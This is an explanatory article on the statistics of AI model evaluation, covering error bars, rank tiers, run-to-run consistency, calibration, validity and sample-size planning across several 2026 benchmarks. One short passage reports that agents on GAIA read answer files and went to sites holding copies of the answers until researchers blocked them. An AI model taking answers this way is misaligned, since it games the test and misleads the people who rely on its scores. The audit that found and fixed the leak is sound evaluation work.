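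Xu and colleagues group systems into tiers using intervals for their ranks. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 systems are in the top tier. The two tied leaders each came first in only about 30% of the resamples, and the third-place system did so in 26%. These tiers use 80% intervals, a fairly lenient choice. With 95% intervals the top tier has 24 systems, and with 99% intervals it has 29.

### Not significant doesn't mean equal

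Systems in the same tier may still differ in quality. Xu and colleagues say explicitly that their tiers stand for unresolved rankings. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses the chosen confidence level to sort models into those in the top K, those outside the top K, and a separate category for those that the data can't place.

With 125 disagreements, the interval for the later checkpoint's lead ran from −1.4 to 7.4 points. It includes zero, so the difference isn't significant. But it also includes a gain of 7 points, which most developers would consider large, so reporting "no difference" would wrongly rule out a gain of that size.

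To show that two checkpoints are practically equal, developers have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini call this an indifference margin, with 2 points as an example, and use it to test whether one model leads by more than the margin. Developers can also use it to test for practical equality, by checking whether the whole interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2 points.

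Nearly equal scores don't show that two checkpoints are equally good. If two checkpoints answered the same 500 questions, and one alone was right on 23 while the other alone was right on 22, their scores would differ by only 0.2 points. But the 95% interval for the difference would run from −2.4 to 2.8 points, which doesn't rule out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction.

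## Does a narrow bar mean a reliable model?

A narrow error bar on a mean score means that the developers know the model's average precisely, not that the model is reliable. We can know the average of a series of coin tosses very precisely, even though each toss is unpredictable. Someone who uses a checkpoint for real work also needs to know whether it would get the same result if it repeated a task.

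### Two models with the same score

Suppose model A always answers the same 250 of an eval's 500 questions correctly and always fails the other 250, while model B has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Both score about 50%, and a single run gives both a standard error of 2.2 points, because the standard error depends only on the score and the number of questions.

A second run on the same questions shows the difference between A and B. A scores 50% again and gets the same 250 questions right. B's score will probably move by a few points, and about 250 of its results will change between right and wrong.

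Averaging more runs changes the 95% half-widths as follows:

| Runs averaged | A, generalized accuracy | B, generalized accuracy | A, reruns only | B, reruns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 points | ±4.4 points | 0 | ±4.4 points |
| 10 | ±4.4 | ±1.4 | 0 | ±1.4 |
| 100 | ±4.4 | ±0.4 | 0 | ±0.4 |

After a hundred runs, B has by far the narrower bar for generalized accuracy, although each of its answers is still a coin toss. All questions are equally hard for B, so it doesn't matter which ones are in the eval. A's bar stays at ±4.4 points because another 500 questions might include more or fewer of the kind it can answer. If the bars cover only variation between reruns, A has the narrower one. So a reader can't tell from the widths which model is more consistent without knowing what the bars cover.

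For most jobs, A is the better model. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that developers can work around failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not failures that occur on different tasks each time. A's users can learn which questions to send elsewhere. B is better only if something can check its answers, because with repeated attempts it will eventually get every question right.

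### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Developers can narrow an error bar by running the eval more times, but this doesn't make the model more stable. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, separates three properties that are easily confused when a score is reported with a single ±: quality (the expected score), stability (how much the score varies between runs) and estimation uncertainty (how precisely the evaluator knows the expected score).

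In Ortin's demonstration, two models repeatedly solved the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, at a high temperature chosen to exaggerate the randomness. The software required at least 30 runs and continued until the 95% interval was no more than 1 point wide from end to end:

| Model | Runs | Mean score | 95% interval | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30 | 93.4% | 92.9% to 93.8% | 1.1 points |
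| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 67 | 82.4% | 81.9% to 82.9% | 2.0 |

The stopping rule made the intervals almost equally narrow, but the models differ considerably in consistency. If results on different problems vary independently, these standard deviations imply that two runs of Gemini disagree on about 4% of the problems, and two runs of Qwen on about 14%. The intervals cover only reruns of these 164 problems, as Ortin states. An interval that covered new problems of the same kind would have a half-width of roughly 3 points for Gemini, instead of 0.4.

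A small standard deviation between runs can be misleading too. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five runs with GLM-5.1 gave overall scores with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The benchmark has 32 test cases, each combining a scenario with a type of user. The agent passed formal verification on 15 of them in all five runs and failed one in all five. On the other 16, it passed in some runs and failed in others, but these differences mostly balanced out in the overall score.

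### Measuring consistency

Reliability here means a model's consistency on the same task. In measurement theory, the word describes the test instead. Stanford University's textbook chapter *Reliability* uses it for whether an evaluation gives the same answer when applied to the same thing twice. An eval of model B with 50,000 questions would be very reliable in that sense, since its scores would vary by only about 0.2 points between runs, but B would be as unpredictable as before on any single question.

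The basic measure of consistency is the prediction variance, which is 0 if the result on each question is always the same and 0.25 if every answer is a coin toss. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, convert it to a scale from 0 to 1:

outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of repeated runs in which the model succeeds on a task. This equals 1 minus four times the average of p̂(1 − p̂). Model A scores 1, and model B approaches 0 as the number of runs grows. The step-40,000 checkpoint, with its prediction variance of 0.105, would approach 0.58.

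With few runs, the measure makes a model look more consistent than it is. Five coin tosses can't split evenly, so model B would score 0.2 on average after five runs, and the checkpoint would score about 0.66. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same number of runs.

Consistency depends on the task as well as the model. On the two BIG-Bench Hard tasks that NIST compared, the same models had nearly equal scores but different consistency, so a checkpoint that is consistent on one eval may not be on another.

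### All attempts or any attempt

Another way to measure consistency is to compare a model's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, written pass@k, with its chance of succeeding every time, written pass^k. For a question with success probability x, these are

any of k = 1 − (1 − x)^k

all of k = x^k

and the eval's result is the average over its questions. With five attempts, model A gets 50% on both measures. Model B gets 97% for any of five and 3% for all five.

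Evaluators usually do more than k runs and average over every possible group of k. Suppose a model succeeds in five of six runs and k is 4. Five of the 15 possible groups of four runs contain no failure, so the estimated chance that all four runs succeed is 33%. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimated chance that at least one of four runs succeeds is 100%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts, and each model answered every prompt six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they had only an 85.8% chance of answering all four prompts in a family correctly four times each.

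If each attempt had the same independent chance of failure, that figure would be between 52% and 72%. The models did better because their failures were concentrated on certain prompts, which makes them a little more like model A than model B. The human testers got 90.8% of the original prompts right, but each person tried a prompt only once, so there is no human figure for 16 attempts and the results don't show that people are more reliable.

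*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long sequences of software requests. In five attempts per task, 19 models succeeded at least once on 85.4% to 92.3% of the 467 tasks, but succeeded all five times on 42.2% to 86.1%. GPT-5.4-mini's all-five score was 26.3 points below its average score, while the gap for the strongest models was only 1.8 to 3.8 points. Reporting only the best of five attempts would hide most of the difference between these models. That score could be acceptable for writing code that a test suite will check, but it would be a poor guide to an agent that issues refunds, because a wrong refund has consequences even if the next attempt is right.

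These measures also need error bars. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models eight times on each of 45 accounting tasks. The best model succeeded in 69% of single attempts, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only 20 of the 45 tasks (44%). The 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from 31% to 59%, and is probably too narrow because the tasks are clustered within the records of six invented companies.

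### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

The first version of Rabanser and colleagues' study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks involving web browsing and files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent tried every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

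Over those two years, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues' reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the ability to predict failures. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which they attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task.

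Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's current results, lists two agents with accuracy of about 50% and outcome consistency of 0.55 and 0.67. With five runs per task, this means two runs of the same task ended differently about 28% of the time for the first agent and 21% for the second. A consistency score is useful only alongside an accuracy score. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80, because it fails most tasks every time.

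Reliability has to matter somewhat less as accuracy rises, because a model that nearly always succeeds can't be very inconsistent. Outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0 to 1 at 50% accuracy, but it must be at least 0.64 at 90% and at least 0.96 at 99%. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the objection that rising accuracy will make reliability less important, and answer that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. Whatever the right threshold, an agent with 99% accuracy that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail about ten of them, and if the failures are unpredictable, users won't know which requests to check.

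### How sure is the model of one answer?

An error bar describes an average, so it can't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer. If the step-40,000 checkpoint scored 70% on 50,000 questions, its bar would be only ±0.4 points, but it would still get about three in ten new questions wrong. Confidence in a single answer has to come from some other measurement:

- the token probability, which is the probability the model gives to the text of its answer, such as the letter B
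- agreement among samples, which is the share of repeated answers that match
- stated confidence, which is a number the model gives when someone asks how sure it is

Such a measure is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise for other levels.

For a model like A, agreement among samples can be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If A gives the same wrong answer every time it sees a question it can't solve, its samples agree perfectly on all 500 questions, including the 250 it gets wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) warns against assuming that stable answers are correct. A model can misread a restrictive word in a question every time, or repeatedly choose a plausible wrong answer.

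Rabanser and colleagues tested stated confidence, partly because users of the leading commercial models generally can't see token probabilities. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They grouped the tasks by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between the two.

On Princeton's leaderboard, calibration scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.93, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points for the worst agent and 7 for the best. Recent models were generally better calibrated than older ones.

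An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and rates its confidence at 80% on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that an agent gave a task it solved a higher rating than a task it failed. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80%, scored 0.54, so its ratings were almost useless for spotting failures.

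On τ-bench, most agents' ratings were no better than random choice for deciding which results to accept. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to tell success from failure. There were just 26 tasks, so a weak ability in the other agents would have been hard to detect.

### A precise score for the wrong thing

A score can also have a narrow bar without measuring what people think it measures. Validity is the extent to which an eval measures what it is supposed to measure. Adding questions or runs doesn't improve validity if they all share the same flaw, just as it doesn't remove the bias of a lenient judge.

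Suppose a quarter of the 500 questions leaked into the checkpoint's training data with their answers, and the checkpoint can solve 60% of the rest. It gets the leaked questions right from memory, so its expected score is 25% + 0.75 × 60%, or 70%. The error bar is ±4.0 points, the same as for a checkpoint that can solve 70% of the questions without a leak. With 50,000 questions and the same share of leaks, the bar would shrink to ±0.4 points, but the score would still be 10 points too high.

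Answers can also leak during the test, and an error bar would not show it. When Princeton's researchers audited their agent software for GAIA, they found the correct answer stored in a file the agent could open. File names revealed which benchmark was being run, and in many cases agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name from the files and blocked common sites that host copies.

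Errors in a benchmark's tasks can make a score wrong without widening its error bar. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues report that another team found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. If all 24 errors led the grader to reject a correct result, a perfect agent would score 52% in every run. The error bar computed from reruns would have zero length, but the score would be 48 points too low. The real effect is probably smaller, because not every error makes a correct result fail.

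Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with results on the 26 sound tasks. Accuracy was clearly higher on the sound tasks, though the faulty ones may also have been harder. Calibration improved more than any other reliability measure, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Consistency didn't reliably improve. A wrong key usually rejects the same correct result every time, so rerunning the eval is a poor way to find it, and someone has to read the questions that good models always fail.

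The tasks may also differ from those in real use. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one leading model had failed it during development. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but the 85.8% for all 16 attempts is therefore not an estimate of how reliably these models do everyday tasks. A company could estimate that by grading the answers to a random sample of its own users' requests.

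### Why is the bar wide or narrow?

A wide bar is also a poor guide to consistency. For right-or-wrong scores from one run, inconsistent answers don't widen the bar at a given accuracy, as models A and B show. When evaluators instead report the spread between runs, a small eval can make an ordinary model look erratic. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, reports three runs of each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point, but on a benchmark with 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. With the same consistency on each question, the step-40,000 checkpoint's scores would vary by 3.2 points on 100 questions and by 1.4 on 500.

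The checks in this table distinguish between the common explanations. Most need only the individual scores. The half-widths come from the running example and other cases above.

| Bar | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Few questions | Recalculate with more questions at the same score. At 70%, the half-width is ±9.0 points with 100 questions and ±4.0 with 500. |
| Wide | Mid-range score | Recalculate for a score near the end of the scale. With 500 questions, it is ±4.4 at 50% and ±1.9 at 95%. |
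| Wide | Clustered questions | Recalculate as if the questions were independent. For 100 passages with five questions each, ±6.0 falls to ±4.0. |
| Wide | Inconsistent answers, which repeats can average out | Run the eval again and count the changed results. Half the changed share is the prediction variance. |
| Wide | Few training seeds | Count the training runs. With three, the multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96. |
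| Narrow | Interval covers only reruns | Recalculate from the differences between question averages. After ten runs of the checkpoint, ±0.9 becomes ±3.0. |
| Narrow | Repeated answers counted as new questions | Compare the n in the formula with the number of different questions. |
| Narrow | Score at or near 0% or 100% | Calculate a Wilson interval. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. |
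| Narrow | Many runs of a model like B | Look at the success rate on each question. If most are close to the average score, the model is inconsistent on nearly every question. |

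## How narrow should the bar be, and what does it take to get there?

An error bar is narrow enough when every value inside it would lead to the same decision. Suppose the developers will release the step-40,000 checkpoint if its true accuracy is at least 60%. Its 95% interval runs from 66% to 74%, so they can release it without running another question. If the threshold were 68%, the interval would be too wide, because it contains values on both sides of 68%.

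At a score of 70%, about 2,000 questions would narrow the bar to ±2 points. But if the true accuracy is exactly 70%, the new score will be below 70% about half the time, and the interval will then include 68%. For an 80% chance of an interval entirely above 68%, the developers need about 4,100 questions.

The same test applies to a choice between two checkpoints. The step-45,000 checkpoint led by 3 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 7.4 points when the two checkpoints disagreed on 125 questions. If both cost the same to use, the developers can take the later one even though the interval includes zero, because the worst value in it is a loss of only 1.4 points. If switching means repeating a month of safety tests, and only a gain of 2 points would justify that, the interval is too wide. Five runs of each checkpoint would narrow it to roughly 0.5 to 5.5 points, assuming the lead stayed at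 3. The developers would then know which checkpoint is better, but not whether the gain reaches the 2 points needed to justify switching.

### How large a difference can a comparison detect?

The false-positive rate is the probability that a comparison detects a difference between two equally good checkpoints, and researchers usually set it at 5%. The comparison's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the comparison would detect with that power.

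Miller gives a formula that connects these quantities to the number of questions. It starts from the standard error of a paired difference:

SE = √((ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B))/n)

Here ω² is the data variance of the difference, meaning how much the gap between the two models' average scores varies from question to question. The models' prediction variances are σ²(A) and σ²(B), and K is the number of answers each model gives per question. The rest follows from the shape of the bell curve:

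1. At a false-positive rate of 5%, an observed lead is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × SE.
2. If the true lead is δ, the observed leads form a bell curve around δ with a standard deviation of SE. In any bell curve, 80% of the values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the center.
3. For 80% of the observed leads to be significant, that point has to coincide with the threshold, so δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE.
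4. The minimum detectable difference is therefore δ = 2.80 × SE. A true lead of only 1.96 × SE would be significant just half the time.
5. Inserting the expression for SE and solving for n gives the number of questions:

n = 2.80² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B))/δ²

In Miller's first example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no prediction noise, because the scores are the probabilities that two models give to the right answers. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power then takes about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new evals should have at least 1,000. But 1,000 is too few to detect that difference when the models write out one answer per question. With a prediction variance of 1/6 for each model, the formula gives about 3,900.

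The second example has 198 questions and the same prediction variance of 1/6. With one answer per question, the minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question lower it to 7.5 points, but more answers could not lower it below about 6.6.

Miller's value of 1/9 for ω² is a small error and should be 1/12, because that is the variance of the difference between two sets of scores that each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, as the paper assumes. With 1/12, the first example needs about 727 questions, and in the second the minimum detectable difference falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

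For the two checkpoints with 125 disagreements, one run of each on 500 questions has a minimum detectable difference of 6.3 points. If the later checkpoint really is 3 points better, the comparison has only a 27% chance of detecting it. A lead has to reach 4.4 points to be significant, so any significant lead will overstate the 3-point improvement. Five runs of each checkpoint would lower the minimum detectable difference to 3.6 points.

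The developers need the variances before they run the comparison, so they have to estimate them from earlier evals with several answers per question. Without such data, they can use Wang's rule that the standard error of a difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For models that score around 70%, multiplying by 2.80 gives:

| Independent questions | Minimum detectable difference |
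|---|---|
| 100 | 12.8 points |
| 500 | 5.7 |
| 2,000 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 |

The formula can also show that an eval is larger than necessary. A random sample of about 165 questions is enough to notice a 10-point drop between checkpoints during training.

### Where to spend the budget

Suppose the developers want to claim that their recipe gives about 70% after 40,000 steps, for questions of this kind and any reasonable wording of the instructions. The squared error of a single score has four parts: 2.1 from the choice of questions, 2.1 from the model's answers, 4.0 from the wording and about 4.2 from the training seed. Together they give a half-width of 6.9 points. The table shows the effect of doubling one item and leaving the others alone, assuming that the effects of the wording and the seed are common to all questions.

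| What they increase | What it reduces | Half-width after doubling | Half-width with an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | Prediction noise | ±6.6 points | ±6.3 points |
| Neighboring checkpoints | Prediction noise and checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise | ±6.4 | ±5.9 |
| Questions | Data noise and prediction noise | ±6.3 | ±5.6 |
| Wordings | Differences between wordings | ±6.3 | ±5.7 |
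| Training runs | Seed noise and prediction noise | ±6.0 | ±4.8 |

A second training run helps most, but it takes far more compute than anything else in the table. Extra wordings can add almost no compute. If the developers assign one of four wordings to each question at random, the model still answers only 500 prompts, and the half-width falls to ±6.0 points, the same as with a second training run. They can also limit the claim to this checkpoint, which leaves ±5.6 points with no extra compute.

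Extra answers per question stop helping once the prediction variance divided by K is much smaller than the data variance. A few answers are usually enough for a single score, but a paired comparison of similar models needs more. In Wang's comparison of two SWE-bench Verified training runs, data noise was about a sixth as large as prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer value, and unlimited answers would cut it to about a sixth.

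Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of SWE-bench Verified it takes to detect an improvement between agents. In their experiments, scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With that much noise, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 attempts per agent. These figures cover only prediction noise, so they apply to claims about these 500 tasks. If the difference had the same data variance as in the running example, even unlimited runs couldn't reliably detect a difference of less than 2.5 points on new tasks of the same kind.

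The developers don't have to fix the number of runs in advance. They can stop when the interval narrows to a preset width, as Ortin did, or when the token budget runs out. Either rule is much safer than stopping as soon as one model's lead is significant, because checking for significance after every run makes a false positive more likely.

If a judge grades the answers, money may be better spent on extra judges than on extra answers. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

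### Letting a pilot decide

Messing also tested whether a small pilot could guide spending on MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge. The experiment used 200 questions and four wordings, and compared three ways of spending the same number of model calls:

- The naive allocation used one wording and asked each question three times.
- The standard allocation used one wording and asked as many different questions as possible, once each.
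- The guided allocation used a pilot of 30 questions to estimate the sources of error, then bought whatever would reduce the error most.

The pilot showed that most of the variance came from differences between questions, so the guided allocation added questions first. Once the other 170 questions were used up, it added new wordings. The standard allocation had nothing left to add, so its error stopped falling. At larger budgets, the guided allocation's error was about half the standard allocation's, and its 95% intervals had at least 97% coverage at every budget. The naive allocation's intervals had 91% and 93% coverage at the two smallest budgets.

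The guided allocation did better than the standard one because no more questions were available. Where more are available, the same pilot results would favor adding questions. The guided allocation halved an error that was also probably small in percentage points, since accuracy under the four wordings ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

A faulty prompt wording can distort a pilot's results. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%, and the results would have favored adding more wordings when the problem was one bad prompt. Reading some of the responses before trusting the percentages can catch this kind of error.

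### Are a few hard tasks enough?

Agent evals often have far fewer items than Miller's 1,000 questions. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, had 89 tasks in version 2.1 and has 66 in version 4.0, released in August 2026. The top agent on the version 2.1 leaderboard scored 83.4% ± 2.2, with five attempts per task. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, reports on its page *Terminal-Bench 4.0* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has the top score, 64.8% ± 3.1, and describes the margin as run-to-run variance.

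If these margins are 95% half-widths from five attempts per task, we can estimate the data noise they leave out. For version 4.0, ±3.1 points corresponds to a prediction variance of about 0.083. A score of 64.8% has a total variance of 0.228, which leaves about 0.145 for differences between tasks.

| Version | Tasks | Top score | Published margin | Estimated margin with the choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
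| 2.1 | 89 | 83.4% | ±2.2 points | ±6.4 points |
| 4.0 | 66 | 64.8% | ±3.1 | ±9.7 |

The published margins of error are too wide to show which model is best. Opus 5.5 leads the second-placed model, Sonnet 5.5, by 3.0 points, but with five attempts per task, the eval can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, even if the comparison is limited to these 66 tasks. It is precise enough to distinguish either model from one that scores 20%.

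Messing reanalyzed the results of 17 models on version 2.0 and included the effect of the agent software, which widened the intervals. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, but the wider intervals overlapped for all 16. Overlap is a weak test, as explained earlier, but the published intervals had made some of these gaps look more certain than they were.

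The usual defense of small evals is that hard tasks carry more information. According to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, existing benchmarks either don't use real-world tasks or are too easy to measure the leading models well. For example, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on the harder version 3.0, which had 74 tasks, according to Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 3.0.

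A wider gap in points isn't necessarily stronger evidence, though. Suppose two agents get the same result on 50 of 100 tasks, and one wins 30 of the other 50 and loses 20. The gap is 10 points. Dropping the 50 ties widens it to 20 points, but the z-score is still about 1.4, because it depends only on the wins and losses. Dropping tasks that every model solves therefore saves money without losing evidence about which model is better. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed two tasks that all the latest models solved in five out of five attempts.

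The harder version seems to have separated Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 better. By Wang's rule, one attempt per task would give their gap a z-score of about 1.2 on version 2.1 and 2.4 on version 3.0. But this is a single pair that the benchmark's developers picked as an illustration, and chance could account for much of a z-score that size.

Wang accepts the argument about hard tasks in an extreme case. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one, because success was so unlikely beforehand. But for the same reason, nearly every attempt will fail and reveal almost nothing. Once models solve some of the tasks some of the time, a success is less surprising and the ordinary statistics apply.

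Wang also points out that a few hard problems can be informative in a job interview because the interviewer sees how the candidate reached the answer and whether it was memorized. An agent may work on a task for hours, but the eval records only a pass or a fail. Wang concludes that smaller, harder evals will need to get more information from each task. Grading the intermediate steps would be one way to do that, although the grader could introduce errors.

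Choosing questions to suit the model can also reduce how many are needed. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab cites work in which decisions based on 50 adaptively chosen questions were as accurate as decisions based on thousands. This requires a large bank of questions of known difficulty, which a new set of 66 agent tasks doesn't provide. Wang doubts that a few questions can give a reliable signal when prediction noise is high.

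Snorkel AI lists a cost of $4,700 for Opus 5.5's full evaluation, or about $14 per attempt if that covers five attempts at each task. At that rate, running about 910 tasks once each would cost roughly $13,000 and give a margin of ±3.1 points, including the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Writing and checking more than 800 new tasks of the same quality would be harder than paying for the runs.
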